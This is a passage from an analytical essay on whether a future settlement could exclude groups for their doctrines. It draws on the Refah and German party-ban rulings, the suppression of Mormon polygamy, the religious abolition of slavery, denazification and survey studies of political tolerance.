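In assessing the risk, the Court noted that Refah had won about 22% of the vote in 1995 and about 35% in local elections in 1996, and that an opinion poll in January 1997 suggested it might win 67% in four years. The party's constitution and coalition programme contained nothing undemocratic, so the case was based on what Erbakan and six other figures had said and done. The Court attributed even the words of ordinary members of parliament to Refah, because the party had put them forward as candidates and had disciplined none of them before the case began.

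Refah's proposed model of society consisted mainly of sharia, which the Court considered incompatible with democracy, and a separate legal system for each religious community. Refah's leaders had also been ambiguous about whether they might use force.

The three dissenting judges in *Case of Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (Fuhrmann, Loucaides and Bratza, 2001) found no evidence that Refah had taken any step towards these aims, before or after entering government. They pointed out that several of the speeches were years old, that nobody had prosecuted the three main leaders for theirs, and that the state could have dealt with individuals under the criminal law. By the applicants' count, Refah was the fifteenth party that Turkey's Constitutional Court had dissolved.

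Some judges who agreed with the result in 2003 had reservations. Georg Ress, joined by Christos Rozakis, warned against reading the Court's two conditions as a general rule, since a party might break a minor law or seek to change one right without deserving dissolution. Anatoly Kovler found it strange to rely on opinion polls in a legal judgment. He also regretted that the Court had rejected plural legal systems without looking more closely at places where they exist.

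Kovler's second point matters for a settlement because of what Erbakan proposed. He told parliament that citizens should choose their own legal system "within a framework of general principles". A settlement with a short floor, under which each star system has its own laws, resembles that proposal on a much larger scale. The Court objected that a state must guarantee everyone's rights and that people cannot waive them. It also objected to dividing citizens by religion, which a territorial division might avoid if anyone could move between territories. But children born in a star system and minds built there would still depend on its laws, and a floor of only eight prohibitions would leave out many of the rights the Court had in mind.

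The requirement of imminent danger would also work differently. Refah was dangerous because it might soon have won an election. In a settlement, a party's share itself gives it the power to carry out its aims, so a tiny sect would become a danger as soon as it received a star system. Other parties could use the Court's reasoning to argue for intervening before the sect received its share.

### Germany's party cases

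Article 21 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, permits bans on parties that, through their aims or their adherents' behaviour, seek to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order". Its drafters had seen the Nazis use elections to reach power. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party, and only the government or either house of parliament can ask it to.

The Court banned the Communist Party of Germany (KPD) in 1956, four years after it banned a neo-Nazi party. It held that a party was unconstitutional only if it both rejected the principles of the constitution and had an actively combative, aggressive attitude towards them. The judges distinguished Marxist-Leninist theory, which people could study and teach, from a political programme that the party meant to carry out.

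The KPD had won only about 2% of the vote in 1953, but the Court held that it could ban a party even if it had no chance of success in the foreseeable future. The European Commission of Human Rights rejected the KPD's complaint in 1957 under the European Convention's clause against the abuse of rights. It relied on the party's declared aim of a dictatorship of the proletariat, during which Convention rights would have ended. Critics have long seen the ban as a Cold War measure that suppressed a weak party because of its ideology.

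The National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party, survived two attempts to ban it. The first collapsed in 2003 because the state had informants in the party's leadership, which made it hard to tell whose views the evidence reflected. In 2017 the Court found that the NPD did intend to abolish the democratic order and that its ideas resembled National Socialism, but it refused the ban because there were no specific and significant signs that the party could succeed. The Court thus abandoned its 1956 position that a party could be banned even if it had no prospect of success. DW's *Top German court strips financing of extreme-right party* gives the NPD's lack of influence as the only reason the ban failed.

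Parliament responded the same year by adding a paragraph to Article 21 that allows the Court to cut off state funding from a party "oriented towards" abolishing the democratic order. The Court first used this power in January 2024, against the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024) explains that a party can lose funding whatever its chances of achieving its aim, but only if it has gone beyond professing that aim and taken significant, planned action towards it.

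The evidence on aims came mainly from the party's manifesto and its leaders' statements. Die Heimat wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnic "people's community", with a lower legal status for everyone outside that community. The evidence of planned action was much more ordinary. The party had about 3,200 members, a youth wing and a women's group. It held conferences, recruited on social media, organised demonstrations and charity events, and stood in elections, winning 0.1% of the national vote in 2021. It had already lost its direct funding because of such results, but Knapp and Chambers reported for Reuters that the ruling also ended its tax relief. The exclusion lasts six years.

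The Court required action as well as unconstitutional aims, so Euronews (2024) simplified slightly when it reported that the party had lost its funding because its "values and goals" were unconstitutional. But the actions the Court counted are things that almost any political party does, and most of them were harmless except for the purpose they served. The requirement protects a solitary believer, but it would do little to protect a group organised well enough to apply for a star system.

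The ruling is therefore a close precedent for denying people a share of the future because of their aims. Die Heimat remained legal, and its members could still vote, campaign and stand for office. The state withheld a benefit it gives other parties, without having to prove that anyone had committed a crime or that the party might ever come to power. The Court answered the complaint of unequal treatment by saying that parties have a claim to equal opportunity only if they respect fundamental democratic principles. People drafting a settlement could use the same argument to refuse a galaxy to those who want slaves.

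There are two differences, though. First, party funding is a small benefit that a party can do without, whereas a share of the future might include everything a group needs to live by its beliefs. Second, the Court objected to Die Heimat because it wanted to rule Germany, where millions of people would have become second-class citizens against their will. A group that settled an empty star system with willing members would have nobody to degrade at first. The objection would apply once the group classed a child or newly built mind as an outsider.

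### The dispute over the AfD

A case against Alternative for Germany (AfD), a nationalist party, could present the Court with the opposite problem to the one it faced with the NPD, which had plainly unconstitutional aims but almost no support. The AfD has plenty of support, polling above 40% in some German states according to Henrich's *Warum so viele Juristen ein AfD-Verbotsverfahren fordern*, but its aims are disputed.

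In May 2025 Germany's domestic intelligence service classified the AfD as a confirmed right-wing extremist organisation, and the party sued. In February 2026 the administrative court in Cologne barred the service from using that label until the court had heard the case in full. According to dpa-AFX's *Verwaltungsgericht Köln* (2026), the judges were sufficiently certain that some people in the AfD were working against the democratic order, but did not think these efforts shaped the party as a whole. The main hearing is due to begin on 10 March 2027, and the losing side can appeal.

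The Society for Civil Rights, a German legal advocacy group, reached a different conclusion in a long report published in June 2026, which argued that an application to ban the AfD would probably succeed. According to news.at's *Gutachten*, the report says that no faction in the party still opposes the radicals publicly and permanently. It also says that the party often expels members, but not those who stand out for their anti-constitutional positions, and it counts the party's co-leader, Alice Weidel, among them. The European judges had similarly attributed speeches to Refah because the party did not discipline the speakers.

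More than 1,000 lawyers then signed an open letter calling for a case to ban the AfD. The organisers said that the party's popularity should make no difference. That position is consistent in principle, but since 2017 a party's popularity has been relevant to whether the Court can ban it at all. Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Court, advised against a case because it would be difficult at present to prove that the legal conditions are met.

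Politicians are divided too. Defence Minister Boris Pistorius and Baden-Württemberg's premier, Cem Özdemir, called for an application in August 2026. Kommersant's *Конституционный суд Германии попросили запретить часть партии «АдГ»* (2026) reports that they wanted a ban in only four states, and that analysts expected such a case to take at least two years. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has repeatedly been sceptical and has called the legal hurdles very high, according to Deutschlandfunk's *AfD-Verbot* (2026). In a May 2026 poll that CORRECTIV's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* cites, 47% opposed a ban and 38% supported one.

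By 2 December 2026, none of the three bodies that can apply to the Court to ban the AfD had done so. Deutschlandfunk's *Antrag auf AfD-Verbotsverfahren vor Innenministerkonferenz weiter umstritten* (2026) reported that day that Germany's state interior ministers were split. Brandenburg's minister called the debate a sign of helplessness, and Thuringia's thought the constitution obliged the state to bring a case. Weidel expected her opponents to seek a ban in 2027. The intelligence services of five states class the AfD's branches there as confirmed extremists.

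The case shows how awkward it is to require both bad aims and a real chance of power. The Court cannot ban a party while it is small, and by the time it is large enough to ban, it may have millions of voters and a better chance of blocking the application. The funding rule avoids this problem because it applies regardless of a party's chances of gaining power, and the 2024 ruling immediately raised the question of using it against the AfD. But the state would still have to show that the aims belong to the party as a whole, and the intelligence service lost on that point in Cologne.

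### The triggers compared

| Rule | What triggers it | What the state need not prove | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement to genocide | A direct public call for genocide, made with genocidal intent | That anyone acted on it | Courts may extend it to hate speech |
| Article 4 of the racial discrimination convention | Spreading racist ideas, or taking part in an organisation that promotes discrimination | A call for violence | It conflicts with free speech and association |
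| Nuremberg declarations | Voluntary membership with knowledge of the organisation's crimes | That the member committed one of them | Guilt is personal, and the charge was new |
| Refah | Undemocratic aims with a real chance of power | Any step to carry out the aims | The state could have prosecuted individuals |
| German party ban since 2017 | Unconstitutional aims, planned action and some chance of success | A crime | It can come too late to be usable |
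| German funding exclusion | Unconstitutional aims and planned action | Any chance of success | It treats parties unequally |

None of these rules applies to private belief. Apart from Article 4, they also tend to carry lighter penalties the further the trigger is from a violent act. People convicted of incitement or SS membership could go to prison, while Refah's leaders lost their party and, for five years, some political rights. Die Heimat lost only money, for a limited period, and its opponents must go back to the Court to extend the exclusion.

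None of these rules is a precedent for permanently denying a party a share because of its aims, which would combine the earliest trigger with one of the heaviest penalties. The German funding rule would be easier to copy if parties divided up space in stages. A settlement could then refuse a party the next allocation because of its aims and planned actions, and hear its case again before the following allocation.

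## Historical cases of doctrines that conflicted with the law

When a law forbids something people believe in, they may give it up, continue in secret, move away, fight or change their doctrine. These responses matter to a settlement as much as the wording of its rules. The United States suppressed plural marriage among the Mormons in the nineteenth century. Christian and Muslim authorities came to condemn slavery, which their predecessors had allowed. After 1945 the Allies tried to remove Nazis from German public life.

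### Plural marriage as a religious duty

Joseph Smith founded the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the Mormon church, in 1830. He set out the doctrine of plural marriage, the marriage of one man to several women, in an 1843 revelation. According to *The Persistence of Mormon Plural Marriage*, an essay in the journal *Dialogue*, Smith taught that God had once lived a life like ours and that people could become gods too. Couples who hoped to become gods had to be "sealed" to each other for eternity. Smith taught that Abraham and other patriarchs had married several women with God's permission, so that their families would keep growing forever.

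A mob killed Smith in 1844, and most of his followers moved west to what became the Territory of Utah. Their leaders publicly defended plural marriage from 1852. Their statements on whether the doctrine required it or only permitted it varied with the speaker and the audience. Brigham Young, who led the church after Smith, once said that only men who entered polygamy would become gods, but he also said that members should at least have faith in the doctrine and not oppose it. One of his counsellors told a court that anyone who could enter plural marriage but did not would be "under condemnation" in the next life.

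A Mormon church counsellor testified for George Reynolds, a church member charged with bigamy. In 1876 the church also added the 1843 revelation on plural marriage to its scriptures to support Reynolds's claim that his religion commanded the practice, hoping that the US Constitution would protect a religious duty. If a settlement exempted parties whose doctrine requires a forbidden act, every party would have the same reason to describe its customs as commandments.

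Most Mormons never practised plural marriage. Historians cited in the *Dialogue* essay estimate that between a quarter and a third of Utah households were polygamous before 1890, and a court found that no more than 20% of marriageable members practised polygamy. Yet the doctrine had enormous prestige. During the federal campaign against it, one believer wrote that the church could not abandon polygamy without giving up every other principle, because it was "the very keystone of our faith". The church did abandon polygamy without giving up every other principle, so adherents' own statements about what they could never give up may be unreliable.

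### Reynolds and Mill

Congress outlawed bigamy in the territories in 1862. George Reynolds, who had two wives, argued that the First Amendment's protection of the free exercise of religion excused him. The Supreme Court's judgment in *Reynolds v. United States* (1879) records evidence that his church considered polygamy a duty of its male members. The Court ruled against him unanimously.

The Court relied on a Virginia statute drafted by Thomas Jefferson, which said that officials should interfere only when principles "break out into overt acts against peace and good order". It concluded that Congress had no power over opinion but could forbid actions. The judges asked whether a government would have to allow human sacrifice by someone who believed it was a necessary part of worship. They reasoned that if belief were an excuse, the same marriage would be a crime for one man and lawful for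 another, and every citizen could become "a law unto himself".

This rule is almost purely act-based, and Empire and American Religion's *Reynolds v. United States* (2024), a classroom edition of the judgment, notes that American courts still apply the principle to people seeking religious exemptions. The principle does not help anyone decide which acts to forbid. Human sacrifice has a victim, but the Court's case against polygamy was that northern and western Europeans had always found it "odious", that it was almost exclusively a feature of Asian and African life, and that it led to despotism. The classroom edition prints the textbook passage behind the despotism claim, in which Francis Lieber argues that the white race is superior. Lawmakers can express contempt for a people by banning its customs as easily as by banning its beliefs, so the drafters of a floor need a better reason than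 disgust for each prohibition.

John Stuart Mill had already discussed the Mormons in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought polygamy violated the principle of liberty because it bound women far more tightly than men. But he opposed a proposal to suppress it by force, since he was not aware that any community had a right to force another to be civilised. The Mormons had left the places where people objected to them and settled in a remote desert. As long as they attacked nobody and let dissatisfied members leave, Mill thought outsiders should send missionaries to argue with them and otherwise leave them alone.

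A group that settles an empty star system and keeps to itself is in much the same position as the Mormons in Utah. Mill's condition that members be free to leave would rule out a faith that kills apostates, since its victims are people trying to leave. The condition is less useful for people who don't want to leave. Mill wrote that Mormon women accepted polygamy because custom had taught them that marriage was the one thing they needed. Children raised in a closed community, or minds built to serve it, might be no more likely to leave.

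### From punishing acts to excluding members

Bigamy was hard to prosecute, so in 1882 Congress made it an offence for a man to live with more than one wife, punishable by six months in prison and a $300 fine. The same law took the vote from polygamists and barred them from public office. According to *The Manifesto and the End of Plural Marriage* (2016), an official essay by The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, these measures at first strengthened members' resolve. Polygamous men went into hiding or moved to Mexico and Canada. George Q. Cannon, one of the church's most senior leaders, wrote that his prison cell had "seemed a heavenly place". A bishop thought the persecution was doing more than anything else to convince Mormon children that their religion was true. The church finished two temples during the campaign against polygamy.

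The Territory of Idaho went further, denying the vote and public office to polygamists, to anyone who taught or encouraged polygamy, and to every member of an organisation that did so. Voters had to swear that they belonged to no such organisation. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this in *Davis v. Beason* in February 1890. Justice Field reasoned that polygamy was a crime, that teaching people to commit a crime was a way of aiding it, and that the legislature could therefore withhold the "privilege" of voting from those who approved of breaking the law. Germany's Constitutional Court argued similarly in 2024, when it withheld public money from a party because of its aims.

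Field quoted *Reynolds* at length but left out an awkward passage from the Virginia statute that the Court had praised in 1879. The passage called it a "dangerous fallacy" for officials to restrain people from spreading principles because those principles might have bad effects. In eleven years the Court had gone from allowing penalties for polygamy to allowing them for advocating it, and then for church membership, even for members who had neither practised nor recommended it. The historian E. Leo Lyman, in *Manifesto (Plural Marriage)*, writes that Idaho denied the vote to Mormons who simply believed in the doctrine. The law depended on membership, not belief, but a monogamous Mormon could satisfy it only by leaving the church or persuading it to change its teaching.

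Congress had also acted against the church itself. An 1887 law dissolved its corporation and sent most of its property to the federal government, though the church kept its main place of worship. The official who took charge of the property held 30,158 sheep, shares in gas and telegraph companies, and about $238,000 in cash. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three in *Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints* in May 1890. The majority said that under the law of charities, a court may redirect property from an unlawful purpose to a similar lawful one. It said the church had used its wealth partly to spread polygamy, so the money could go to schools instead.

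The majority in *Mormon Church v. United States* knew of the finding that at most 20% of marriageable members practised polygamy, but it did not treat the rest as innocent owners. It called the organisation of a community to spread the practice "a return to barbarism". Chief Justice Melville Fuller dissented. According to Citizendium's article on the case, he accepted that Congress could make polygamy a crime but denied that this allowed it to confiscate property on the ground that the owners might be criminals.

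The church gave way a few months after these rulings, when twenty-eight years of laws against polygamy, with many prison sentences in the 1880s, had not been enough. This is evidence against preferring rules about acts. Lyman calls the Idaho decision the most crucial development, because opponents in Congress promptly proposed a bill to spread the disfranchisement beyond Idaho. But the pressures overlapped, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The church could also end them by abandoning one practice, whereas a permanent exclusion would have given it no reason to change.

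Idaho, at least, was slow to accept that the Mormon church had changed. After Idaho became a state, its legislature required voters to swear that they had not belonged to an organisation that taught polygamy at any time since 1 January 1888. A newspaper report headed *Unconstitutional* describes how a Mormon who refused the oath went to court, where a district judge struck the law down. Because the oath covered past membership, a change in the church's teaching could not have helped him satisfy it.

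The U.S. Supreme Court later abandoned part of the Idaho precedent. In *Romer v. Evans* (1996), which concerned a Colorado measure that denied gay people protection from discrimination, the majority said that *Davis* was "no longer good law" to the extent that it let a state deny the vote to people for advocating a practice. A state may still take the vote from people convicted of serious crimes. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, pointed out that the Court had cited *Davis* with approval only three years earlier. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish advocacy only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

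### The Manifesto and after

Some federal officials were looking for a way to seize the church's four temples in Utah, where Mormons believed that ceremonies could save the dead as well as the living. After a conversation with the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, Marriner Merrill, who ran one of the temples, recorded that a public announcement seemed to be the only way to keep the temples. He added that the ceremonies were considered "of more importance than continuing the practice of plural marriage for the present". The leaders could set aside one religious duty to protect another because their doctrine valued many things besides polygamy.

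The announcement, known as the Manifesto, came on 25 September 1890 and appears in Mormon scripture as *Official Declaration 1*. In it, Woodruff denied that the church was still teaching polygamy, said he would submit to the law, and advised members "to refrain from contracting any marriage forbidden by the law of the land". The statement did not mention a revelation or call polygamy wrong.

Woodruff added the religious explanation later, telling a congregation in 1891 that God had shown him what would happen if the practice continued, including the loss of the temples and the imprisonment of the leaders. He said that he would have let the temples go, and gone to prison himself, if God had not commanded otherwise. A political concession could not have released members who believed that God had commanded plural marriage, because they thought that only God could release them. A revelation could,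 though outsiders may suspect that it was convenient. The church had an office whose holder could announce such a release, and the members who voted to accept the Manifesto recognised Woodruff as the only man on earth with the necessary authority. A faith that believes revelation ended centuries ago has no such office and would have to reinterpret its texts.

As a second justification, Cannon quoted a scripture in which God excuses people who try to carry out a commandment but are prevented by their enemies. Such an excuse lets believers obey the law without disowning their doctrine, but it may last only as long as their enemies can stop them. Many leaders did regard plural marriage as merely suspended.

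Plural marriage ended slowly. Joseph F. Smith, another church leader, wrote to one of his wives that the Manifesto did not affect them, and many husbands went on living with all their wives. Woodruff's promise covered only American law, so officials quietly continued to perform plural marriages in Mexico and Canada. An incomplete ledger lists 315 marriages performed outside the temples between October 1890 and September 1903. Of these, 25 were plural, including 18 in Mexico. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints takes this as a sign that its leaders were following the Manifesto in good conscience as they understood it. Critics could equally say that the leaders had found the narrowest reading that would satisfy the government.

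Congress still rewarded the change. In 1893 it passed a resolution returning the church's seized personal property because the church had given up polygamy, and in *United States v. Mormon Church* the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to Utah's court to carry out the resolution. Utah became a state in 1896 with a constitution that prohibited polygamy. Congress had made the ban a condition of admission and, as Scalia noted in his dissent, required that it be irrevocable without the consent of the United States.

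Utah's admission to the Union is the closest precedent in this history for a settlement that limits acts. Utah gained control over most of its own affairs in return for a lasting promise about conduct, and Congress did not ask anyone to renounce the 1843 revelation. The promise still had to be enforced. Congress refused to seat B. H. Roberts, a Mormon elected to the House, after learning that he had three wives. When Utah then sent Reed Smoot, a Mormon with one wife, to the Senate, legislators spent four years debating whether he could be loyal both to his church and to the law. During those hearings, in April 1904, the church threatened to excommunicate anyone who entered a new plural marriage. It later expelled John W. Taylor, one of its twelve apostles, who insisted on his right to keep performing plural marriages.

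The 1843 revelation on polygamy is still in the Mormon canon as section 132 of the *Doctrine and Covenants*. The heading above the Manifesto refers readers to it and says that monogamy is God's standard for marriage "unless He declares otherwise". The doctrine now forbids the polygamy it once required, but it allows that God could command it again.

Members whom the church had excommunicated formed separate groups, usually called Mormon fundamentalists, which still practise plural marriage in Utah, Texas and elsewhere. The *Dialogue* essay attributes their persistence to how strongly the early church had praised the practice. In 2011 a Texas court sentenced Warren Jeffs, the leader of one of these groups, a closed community, to life in prison for sexually assaulting two girls, aged 12 and 15, whom he called his wives. In 2020 Utah reduced polygamy between consenting adults to a minor offence.

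### Religious defences of slavery

Slavery is a different kind of case because neither Christianity nor Islam required anyone to own slaves. Leviticus let the Israelites keep foreigners as property for life, and letters in the New Testament told slaves to obey their masters. The Quran allowed slavery, including sexual relations between owners and enslaved women, but recommended freeing slaves and made it a way to atone for certain sins. Classical Muslim jurists presumed that people were free and could be enslaved only through birth to a slave mother or capture in lawful war against non-Muslims. Christian theologians accepted similar grounds for centuries. Owners and traders in both traditions routinely ignored these limits.

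Christians were divided on slavery long before the law changed. In 1776 the Quakers' main assembly in Philadelphia told members to free their slaves or face expulsion. In 1845 white Baptists in the American South founded their own convention after a dispute over whether slaveholders could serve as missionaries. James Henley Thornwell, a Presbyterian theologian in South Carolina, argued that the church had no authority to condemn as sinful what the Bible permitted. The Vatican denounced the slave trade in 1839, yet in 1866 its doctrinal office still said that slavery as such did not conflict with natural or divine law. Pope Leo XIII condemned slavery in 1888, and the Second Vatican Council listed it among crimes against human dignity in 1965. In 1995 the Southern Baptists apologised for having defended it.

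Muslim authorities abolished slavery just as unevenly. Ahmad Bey, the ruler of Tunis, abolished it in 1846, almost twenty years before the United States did. He argued that owners mistreated their slaves and that traders had enslaved many of them unlawfully, so two leading religious scholars could support him without saying that the Quran was mistaken. Scholars elsewhere resisted. In 1855, one in Mecca declared that a rumoured ban on the slave trade violated Islamic law, and an uprising followed. When the Ottoman Empire banned the African slave trade in 1857, it exempted the region around Mecca. Saudi Arabia abolished slavery in 1962 and Mauritania in 1981.

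In both traditions, slavery ended mostly because governments forced the change, through civil war in the United States and often under British pressure in Muslim countries. Believers could then give up their slaves without sinning, and both religions had always praised people who freed slaves. Islamic law also offered a way to ban slavery, since many jurists hold that a ruler may prohibit something merely permitted if the public good demands it, though a ruler cannot abolish a duty this way. Nineteenth-century Mormons, by contrast, had been told that giving up plural marriage would risk their place in heaven.

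Religious authorities found it harder to condemn slavery than to give it up. An authority that calls slavery evil in itself has to explain why its scripture allowed slavery and why revered figures owned slaves. Thornwell refused to condemn it in this way, and many others delayed for generations. Followers of a doctrine that permits slavery can obey a ban at once without condemning the practice, though the permission may remain in the texts for someone to revive.

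The Islamic State, the armed group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, turned an old permission to keep slaves into a test of faith. In August it attacked the Yazidis, a religious minority in northern Iraq, killed thousands of them and enslaved thousands of women and children. In October its magazine, *Dabiq*, published a defence called *The Revival of Slavery Before the Hour*. The article said that enslaving the families of unbelievers was an established part of Islamic law and that any Muslim who denied or mocked this had left Islam. It did not say that every Muslim must own slaves, but it presented the return of slavery as a sign that the end of the world was near.

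More than 120 Muslim scholars had already condemned the practice in an open letter to the group's leader in September 2014. They wrote that Islam forbids the reintroduction of slavery, that Muslims had agreed on abolition for a century, and that Muslim countries had signed treaties against it. The Quran commands believers to keep their agreements, so the treaties gave these scholars a religious reason as well as a legal one to oppose slavery. If other faiths also treat agreements as religiously binding, joining a settlement could give their members a new duty to respect its floor.

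The letter was good evidence of what Muslim authorities now teach, but it did not stop the enslavement, which ended when armies took the last of the group's territory in 2019. As arguments from later consensus and treaties usually do, the letter left open whether slavery had been wrong when earlier Muslims practised it. A group that rejects the consensus can go back to the older texts, as Mormon fundamentalists did with section 132.

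### Denazification

Denazification, the Allies' programme to remove Nazis and their influence from German public life, excluded people mainly because of their membership and past positions. Idaho had done the same in some respects, but on a much smaller scale. The Nazi party had about eight million members at the end of the war. The Nuremberg judgment on criminal organisations did not cover most of them, so the occupation authorities needed another way to sort them.

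In the American zone the main tool was at first a questionnaire with 131 questions, covering jobs, income, military service, foreign travel, membership of dozens of Nazi organisations and how people had voted in November 1932. Lying was risky because American troops had captured the party's membership files. A law of March 1946 then gave the work to German tribunals and required every adult to fill in a shorter form. About 13 million people did so, and about 3.6 million of them were chargeable under the law.

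The tribunals placed people in five categories. By the time they had finished most of their work in the American zone, they had dealt with about 950,000 cases.

| Category | Typical consequence | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Major offenders | Up to ten years in a labour camp, loss of property | 1,650 |
| Offenders (activists, militants and profiteers) | Labour camp, loss of property, a bar on public office | 22,100 |
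| Lesser offenders | Probation and fines | 106,400 |
| Followers | A fine | 485,000 |
| Exonerated | None | 18,500 |

The tribunals closed most of the remaining cases without a classification, largely because of amnesties. These also covered most people whose cases never reached a hearing. The accused had to rebut the law's presumption against them, and they collected testimonials from priests, neighbours and colleagues, which Germans called *Persilscheine* after a washing powder. Tribunals also tended to handle simple cases first, so minor members often received their penalties while the rules were strict, and many serious offenders' cases came up later, when everyone wanted to finish. In his study of Bavaria, the historian Lutz Niethammer called the system a "factory of followers".

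By 1948 the United States wanted West German help against the Soviet Union and pressed the denazification tribunals to finish their work. In 1951 the West German parliament gave most officials who had lost their posts after the war a right to return, except those the tribunals had placed in the two worst categories. Hans Globke, who had co-written an official commentary on the Nazi race laws, ran the chancellor's office from 1953. A commission led by the historian Manfred Görtemaker and the lawyer Christoph Safferling reported in 2016 that 90 of the 170 senior lawyers in the Justice Ministry between 1949 and 1973 had been Nazi Party members. Authorities in the Soviet zone removed more people, but they also used denazification to intern political opponents and seize their property.

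The programme did not quickly change what people thought. In American surveys between late 1945 and the end of 1946, an average of 47% of respondents in the American zone agreed that National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out. In August 1947 the figure was 55%. Some of them may have been thinking of the promise of jobs and order rather than the murders, and people had reasons to be careful when an occupying army questioned them. But nothing in the surveys suggests that the programme's questionnaires and tribunals were winning them over.

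Attitudes did change later. In 1955 about half of West Germans told pollsters that Hitler would have been one of the greatest German statesmen but for the war, and by 1967 only about a third did. Historians disagree about how much denazification contributed. Norbert Frei argues that West Germany combined generous amnesties for former Nazis with firm limits on anyone who tried to revive the movement. Hermann Lübbe argued in 1983 that public silence about individual pasts had helped former Nazis become citizens of a democracy. Mikkel Dack's 2023 study of the denazification questionnaires finds that the process itself had more effect, because people who had to account for their lives wrote accounts in which they had never really been Nazis, and some came to live by them. Prosperity and a new generation also mattered.

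The tribunals used party membership as a proxy for belief, so they caught opportunists as well as committed Nazis and missed people who held Nazi views but had never joined. The Allies and the new German government later readmitted former Nazis, partly because they needed teachers, judges and railway managers. A government with AI systems that could do those jobs might never need to readmit anyone.

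### How far the cases generalise

The Mormon case shows that a religion can abandon an act its doctrine once required, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Historians know such cases well partly because the change was dramatic, and other believers have refused to yield. Jehovah's Witnesses in Nazi Germany would not serve in the army or give the Hitler salute. The regime sent thousands of them to prisons and camps and executed more than two hundred for refusing military service, but their doctrine did not change. Estimating the odds that an unknown faith would yield would require a list of doctrines chosen before anyone knew whether each would change.

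The states in these cases were also far stronger than the people they were trying to change. Mormons were a small community in a country of sixty million that controlled their courts, their land and their admission as a state. Germany had surrendered unconditionally to armies that occupied all of it. Even so, Mormon leaders used the one refuge within reach, Mexico, where plural marriages continued for more than a decade after the Manifesto. A defended star system would give such a group a permanent refuge.

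In none of these cases did a doctrine consist in the forbidden act itself and its adherents then live under a ban in their own territory. The core of Nazism came closest, since its leaders pursued the destruction of the Jews as an end in itself, even when they badly needed the trains and guards for the war. The Allies destroyed the Nazi state and hanged or imprisoned many of those leaders, rather than offering them a share of Europe on condition that they stop killing. They then dealt with millions of followers, most of whom also wanted jobs, homes and a quiet life.

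## Studies of tolerance, party bans and leaving violent groups

An act-based settlement assumes that people can tolerate a doctrine they hate, and that its followers can give up the act while keeping the doctrine. There are only a few historical cases of either, but researchers have asked thousands of people about tolerance, tracked what happened after party bans, and counted how many people convicted of terrorism return to it.

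### Whether people object to acts or to values

In the early 1950s, while Senator Joseph McCarthy was hunting for communists in American public life, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer surveyed Americans about the civil liberties of communists, socialists and atheists. Most thought it right to restrict those liberties. As Capoccia (2018) recounts in *Militant Democracy and the Study of Political Tolerance*, Stouffer found politically active people more tolerant than the rest of the public, and he expected better education to make everyone more tolerant.

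When researchers repeated his questions in the 1970s, Americans seemed more tolerant. Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus (1979), in *An Alternative Conceptualization of Political Tolerance*, thought the increase was an illusion, because someone who has stopped worrying about communists has nothing to tolerate when a communist gives a speech. They asked each respondent to name the group he or she liked least, then asked about that group's rights. By this measure Americans were about as intolerant as before, but they no longer agreed on whom to silence. Gibson (1986), in *Pluralistic Intolerance in America*, replied that people who would repress left-wing groups also tend to support repressing right-wing ones. Some of what looks like hostility to a particular doctrine may be a general readiness to restrict people's rights.

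The least-liked method shows how people treat the group they hate most, but not how they treat other groups they dislike. In *Frihed for Loke såvel som for Thor?* ("Freedom for Loki as well as Thor?"), Petersen, Slothuus and colleagues (2007) instead asked a representative sample of Danes in spring 2006 about eight groups. Each person answered questions about two groups chosen at random, so between 460 and 520 people answered about each group. The questions were whether the group's representatives should be free to join public debate, speak in upper secondary schools and hold demonstrations, and whether it should be easier for the police to tap their phones.

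| Group | Average share of tolerant answers (%) | Would let it speak in schools (%) | The same, adjusted for dislike and perceived threat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo-Nazis | 42 | 31 | 40 |
| Islamic fundamentalists | 44 | 44 | 52 |
| Biker gangs | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Autonome (militant anarchists) | 58 | 48 | 49 |
| Far right | 62 | 61 | 58 |
| Christian groups opposed to homosexuality and abortion | 67 | 65 | 63 |
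| Far left | 70 | 72 | 64 |
| Muslims in general | 70 | 74 | 67 |

Dislike and fear explain only part of the ranking. Allowing for them narrows the gap between Muslims and neo-Nazis on school talks from 43 points to 27. The researchers suspected that Danes associate the groups at the top of the table with violence. Their article on the same eight groups, *Freedom for All?* (2010), argued that people grant rights even to groups they dislike or fear, if those groups respect other people's rights. The bikers fit this explanation well. They have hardly any political doctrine to object to, yet Danes were less willing to grant rights to them than to Christian groups whose doctrine was very unpopular.

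The results for Muslims fit poorly with the idea that dislike affects how people treat a group mainly when they see it as violent. Among Danes who felt no sympathy for the group in question, the strength of their dislike made little difference to how they treated the far left or the far right. It made at least as much difference for Muslims as for neo-Nazis, though Danes did not generally regard ordinary Muslims as violent. Comparing groups also has a basic weakness. Neo-Nazis differ from the rest of the far right in their beliefs as well as their reputation for violence, so a survey that only names the groups cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

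The answers were not very firm either. After asking whether a group should be allowed to demonstrate, the researchers gave an argument against the person's answer. They did this for the neo-Nazis, the autonome, the far left and the far right. Overall, 27% of those with a clear opinion switched sides. Hearing that the group's demonstrations often turned violent changed the minds of 30% of people who had been willing to allow a demonstration. Hearing that the constitution gives every group the right to demonstrate changed the minds of 27% of those who had been unwilling.

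In *Setting limits to tolerance* (2023), German researchers described similar groups as either violent or peaceful to separate the effect of violence from that of doctrine. Respondents of all political leanings showed little tolerance for violent groups, which supports the idea that people object to acts. But respondents also tolerated right-wing and religious groups less than left-wing groups when the description contained no violence.

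Bjånesøy (2021), in *Political (In)tolerance of the Far-Right*, asked Norwegians whether an invented far-right group should be free to hold an event, and varied how the group was described. Respondents were more willing to allow the event if the group denied being extremist and excluded extreme members, and less willing if its ideological origins were suspect or some members had convictions for racist speech. A group cannot change its origins even if it changes its rules, so some respondents were judging it for something it could not undo. Idaho's oath similarly counted past membership of the Mormon church against people.

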